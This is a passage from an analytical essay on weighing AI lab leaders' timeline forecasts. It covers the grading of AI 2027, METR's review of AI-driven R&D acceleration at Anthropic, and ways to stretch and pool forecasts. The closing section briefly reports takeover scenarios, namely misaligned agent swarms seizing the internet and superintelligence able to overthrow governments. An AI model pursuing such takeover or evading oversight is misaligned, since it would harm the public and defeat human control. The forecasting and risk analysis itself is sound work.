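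Enthusiasm could also lead people to predict advances too early. In 2024 an AI engineer gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. The forecast was wrong by less than a year, while the typical researcher's was wrong by decades.

### How fast was *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI. It describes month by month how AI might come to do its own research and become superhuman in 2027. Because it includes many numbers, it can be checked more thoroughly than a single remark in an interview. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the forecast pace. In July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75%. At 65%, changes that the scenario fits into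 ten months would take just over 15, and at 75% they would take about 13.

They calculated the average pace for each kind of measure, then averaged those results. Averaging over individual predictions instead would have given a February figure of 75%, or 84% using the median. They preferred the lower result, which is less favorable to their own scenario, and this makes their grading easier to trust.

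The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred on several measures. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. It also predicted that an AI company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value in October. The forecasters also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research, which put that measure behind schedule. The length of tasks AI could complete was close to the intended forecast, but well behind the published graph, which contained an error.

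Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented the 2027 scenario as roughly the most likely course of events, but their median dates were later. Progress at three-quarters of the scenario's pace therefore does not show that they were badly calibrated. A reader who treated the scenario as a timetable would still have expected events too early, but by a much smaller margin than most readers of Kurzweil or Moravec.

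### Jobs and the economy

Revenue grew faster than almost anyone predicted. Even *AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario, had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, but is still within his range.

Amodei underestimated his own company's growth. Early in 2026 he told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the past three years, to $9 billion or $10 billion, and guessed that growth would slow somewhat that year. Instead it sped up, exceeding the pace that would have brought revenue to about $53 billion by September.

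The wider economy has changed much less. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or national income by the autumn of 2026, and there had been none. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted lab leaders' short timelines with experts' longer ones. Recent progress in capability has been closer to the leaders' view. Most of the leaders' large claims about employment have deadlines that have not yet passed, and the ones that have come due, by Hinton and Altman, were mostly wrong.

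Earlier authors were also more accurate about what technology would be able to do than about its effects, but the evidence about AI is mixed. In the State of AI Report, predictions about products, adoption and company behaviour scored 75% (10 predictions), compared with 63% for research (16) and 38% for investment (4), counting partial successes as half. These groups are small, and the predictions cover only the next year. Many of the products are already in development, and customers have started to sign up, when the predictions are made.

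## How much weight should a lab leader's forecast get?

Lab leaders' biggest forecasts are that AI will equal or beat people at most kinds of thinking. None of the forecast dates has passed yet, and most fall between 2027 and 2030. Leaders have judged recent progress well enough that these forecasts can't be dismissed, but they have often expected advances too soon, so the stated dates aren't reliable enough to plan around.

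### Open forecasts in late 2026

The forecasters are predicting different milestones. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system that has learned only what people knew in 1911 tries to work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, reports a forecast by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines. Schulman's milestone is AI that beats top experts at all the mental work people can do on a computer. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defined in an October 2024 essay as a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields.

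Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts when two milestones will be reached. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. For the first milestone's date, the group assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

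The LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters has the strictest definition, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation and limits the cost. Its median date of 2050 assumes that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's chance of that as 80%. If it does happen, experts see a one-in-four chance that it will be by the end of 2039, so the overall chance by then is about 20%. The overall chance rises to about 40% by 2050 and passes 50% only in the late 2050s.

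Two other forecasts are useful for comparison. 80,000 Hours reports the average forecast on Metaculus, where AGI has to meet four conditions. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, about AI more competent than any human expert.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | About 2011 | AGI | 50% by 2028 |
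| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI | "could come as early as 2026" |
| Schulman | September 2026 | AI beats top experts at all computer-based work | In three to four years |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | In two to three years |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
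| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AGI (four conditions) | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AGI (panel's definition) | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions, since an AI that can do AI research may not be able to do an accountant's job cheaply. But Erdil and Kokotajlo answered the same question. They disagree about how likely a "software-only singularity" is, in which AI finds ways to get more out of a fixed stock of chips and data, the improved AI finds further ways, and the loop produces perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10% to 20% chance of this within three years, and expects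 full automation around 2040. Erdil and Hassabis work for the same company, so insiders disagree with one another about as much as with outsiders.

### What would make the forecast false?

Readers should work out what would count against a forecast before giving it any weight. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six things people may mean by an AI "timeline", including the time until a system with certain abilities exists, until it affects the physical world, and until human decisions can no longer change what happens. These events could be years apart.

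Restating Hassabis's remark as "by October 2029, a system passes the Einstein Test" makes it checkable, although he might object that the test is harder than AGI requires. Amodei's "as early as 2026" can't fail, because it would be consistent with powerful AI arriving in 2080. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) provides a better deadline. It notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, which means by 2030.

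The next step is to decide whether the claim is about capability, adoption or social effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. This is a capability forecast if he means that AI will discover the treatments, but if he means that patients will get well, it also depends on trials, regulators and hospitals. The first drugs against PCSK9 reached patients 12 years after researchers linked the gene to cholesterol. If AI found an equally good target for every disease tomorrow and the drugs took as long, patients would get them in 2038, two years after the end of his forecast period. AI may well shorten the laboratory work, but a trial still has to follow patients long enough to see whether they stay well.

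### What can the speaker see?

Lab leaders have evidence that outsiders cannot check. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, sent staff to work at Anthropic for about 11 weeks from August to October 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers.

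METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

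A chief executive who has watched this happen has evidence that a panel of economists lacks. But private evidence can be hard to interpret, even for the people who have it. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. Reports from insiders can also be weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) objected that a survey of model use that Anthropic had cited in a risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size and framing, and noted that it is difficult to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

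A lab leader's private knowledge helps most in predicting what the company's own models will be able to do over the next year or so. It helps much less in predicting what customers or regulators will do, as with the managers who forecast their own company's earnings.

### Stretching a date

Todd found that what lab leaders said would take six months took six to 18 months, so a simple correction is to multiply the stated wait by one to three. The earlier end of Hassabis's range, two years, then becomes two to six years, or October 2028 to October 2032. The later end, three years, becomes as much as nine years, or October 2035.

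The factor comes from short forecasts and may not hold for longer ones. It could be larger for a two-year forecast, which may depend on something nobody has done yet, whereas a six-month forecast is often about something the company has already half built. It could also be smaller. If short forecasts slip because testing and release take up to a year longer than planned, the right correction is to add up to a year, which turns two years into two to three.

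The ratio of the actual wait to the promised one varies widely among leaders. Legg expected a proto-AGI in eight years, and it took about 1.3 times as long. Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, but the wait reached at least 14 months, a factor of 2.3 or more. In April 2019, Musk promised a million robotaxis within about 20 months, and that factor has passed four and is still rising. When a speaker has a track record, it is a better guide than the general rule. The far end of the range is a late date, but the actual date could be later still.

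Changes in the pace of progress also affect the correction. If a milestone needs six years of work at today's pace, but the pace doubles every year, the work would take only about two years and four months (solving (2^t − 1) / ln 2 = 6 for t, the wait in years). But a leader who expects such acceleration has probably already allowed for it, so a reader who shortens the date again would count it twice.

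When a forecast includes intermediate steps, readers can compare its pace with actual progress before the deadline. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario's final stretch, from automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of all happening in 2027. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, not counting any help from AI.

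Such dates can change quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lose all its human software engineers instead, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in their original method, which predicted this milestone from the length of tasks that AI can complete. Nobody knew what length would be enough. In November the group moved its dates earlier again, mainly because of METR's assessment. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but a date that moves by more than a year in one quarter is a rough estimate, even when it is given to the month.

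### Pooling a leader with a panel

A stretched date still rests on one person's view, so the last step is to combine it with other forecasts of the same event. Suppose a leader gives an event a 60% chance and a panel gives it 20%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, which makes these odds of 1.5 and 0.25. Averaging the logarithms of the odds at equal weights is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root. The result is odds of about 0.61, or a 38% chance. For other weights, the sum is:

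pooled log-odds = w × ln(1.5) + (1 − w) × ln(0.25), where w is the weight on the leader.

| Weight on the leader | Pooled log-odds | Pooled chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.94 | 28% |
| 50% | −0.49 | 38% |
| 75% | −0.04 | 49% |

A plain average would give 30%, 40% and 50%, so the method makes little difference here. It matters more when somebody is nearly certain. If the leader had said 99%, averaging log-odds at equal weights would give 83%, compared with about 60% for a plain average. Relying on the 83% is dangerous unless the leader is well calibrated, so a reader should correct for overconfidence before pooling. Musk's dates were supposed to have a 50% chance each, but only 16% of the predictions that Greenberg and M. checked came true on time, so a reader should treat a similar "50%" from him as something closer to 16%.

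The weights should be based on how accurate the leader and the panel were on past questions that both answered. Suppose they had already disagreed this way on ten questions, with the leader at 60% and the panel at 20% each time. If four of the ten events happened, the best forecast to give every time would have been 40%. Averaging the two forecasts in log odds gives 40% when the leader's weight is about 55%. If three events happened, the best weight would have been 30%, and if five happened, 77%. Real forecasts vary from question to question, but a scorer can try a range of weights on old questions and keep the one with the lowest Brier score. In this example, though, a single event moves the best weight by more than 20 points, so ten questions are too few to justify going far from equal weights.

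Selecting forecasters by their record can make forecasts much more accurate if the record covers enough questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared AI forecasting programs with a team of ten professional forecasters. The pooled forecasts of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while those of all 274 programs scored 12.08 below. No lab leader has a comparable record, because leaders rarely give probabilities or answer the questions that forecasting panels answer.

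For now, the weights are partly a matter of judgement. For capabilities one or two years ahead, giving a leader's forecast about half the weight seems reasonable, because expert panels have underestimated the speed of progress. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That happened after about a year. For adoption and social effects, which leaders have predicted badly, a quarter or less would be safer.

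Half the weight is already generous for one person's forecast, since the panel's figure summarizes the views of hundreds. Several leaders who agree should not each get a further share, because they see similar results and talk to the same people. Forecasts that rest on the same evidence should not be counted separately either. METR studied Anthropic's data, and the AI Futures Project then used METR's estimate to bring its own dates forward. Treating Amodei, METR and the AI Futures Project as three independent sources of evidence for the acceleration would count one company's figures three times.

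The forecasts also have to describe the same event. Hassabis's AGI and LEAP's are different events, so forecasts of them cannot be averaged, but Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's "higher than 50%" can. With equal weights, their average is at least 33%.

### Are the old books a fair guide?

Today's leaders have motives similar to those of Gates and Collins. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest share offering ever when METR published its assessment. Like earlier authors, leaders also tend to treat an ability as though people were already using it. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues against this in *What will be left for us to work on?*. He takes self-improving AI seriously, but thinks no milestone that a company reaches in its laboratory will suddenly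 put everyone out of work.

In the conversation that 张 reports, Schulman also said that a new model amazes people when it comes out, then begins to seem slow-witted once they have used it for a while. He thought this cycle might repeat more often than people expect, because models still lack judgement in research and engineering. A leader who makes a forecast in the first week after a release will probably be too optimistic.

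But the comparison is weaker in other ways. In 1999 Kurzweil made predictions for 10 and 20 years ahead, and the 20-year predictions were less accurate. Most of the lab leaders' dates are one to five years away, and the leaders have seen models that the public has not. They also learn of their mistakes sooner. Moravec had to wait more than a decade to find out that the robots he predicted had not arrived on time, whereas Todd had corrected the two main errors in his early forecasts by the end of 2025, within a year of making them, and found that his later forecasts were more accurate.

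Fast feedback needs good tests, and many tests are becoming too easy for AI. A mathematics test on which the best model scores 94% can't show much further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, so lab leaders may soon have to rely more on impressions.

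The biggest difference is that AI now speeds up AI research, whereas sequencing machines did not design their successors and robot vacuums did not improve robot hands. If the speed-up continues, past delays will overstate future ones. Kurzweil also predicted that progress would feed on itself, but he inferred it from a curve, while METR had a company's internal data. Even the forecasters who expected a speed-up underestimated it. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Mowshowitz thinks many people were only making an update they should have made months before, and he still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

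This difference applies mainly to AI's capabilities. Faster research does not make a hospital change its procedures or a court settle who is liable for a mistake. The old books are therefore a poor guide to what AI will be able to do in two years, but still a good one to how long people will take to use it. If AI became able to run companies and build factories by itself, we would need to reconsider how well the books predict the pace of adoption too.

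### Forecasts of danger

Commercial motives could lead a lab leader to exaggerate a danger or play it down, so knowing that someone sells AI isn't enough to decide which way to correct their warnings. A warning can advertise a product's power or encourage rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused him of hype and of trying to capture regulators. But a warning can also frighten customers and investors. Amodei made his shortly before his company's share offering, while calling for the industry to slow down.

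Companies can also understate a risk. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

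Danger forecasts are also harder to score. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is about what the agents could do, so it could be right even if no attack happens. If companies improve their safeguards and nothing happens, the warning may have been wrong or may have helped prevent an attack. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Patel (2026) says in *Paul Christiano* that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI. If no such superintelligence appeared in that year, it would be only weak evidence against him, since he thinks that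 outcome is twice as likely.

Panels give a useful comparison because most of their members have no AI company to promote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. Experts put a quarter of their 62%, or roughly 16%, before the end of 2031.

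A reader can also take the chance of rapid AI progress from one source and the danger it would bring from another. LEAP's experts gave a 1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is rapid, and 0.08% if it is slow. If a panel gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and we ignore anything between rapid and slow, the overall risk is about 0.26% (0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.08%). With a leader's 60%, it is about 0.63%. Using the leader's forecast of progress therefore more than doubles the estimated risk, even though the estimates of danger still come from LEAP's experts.
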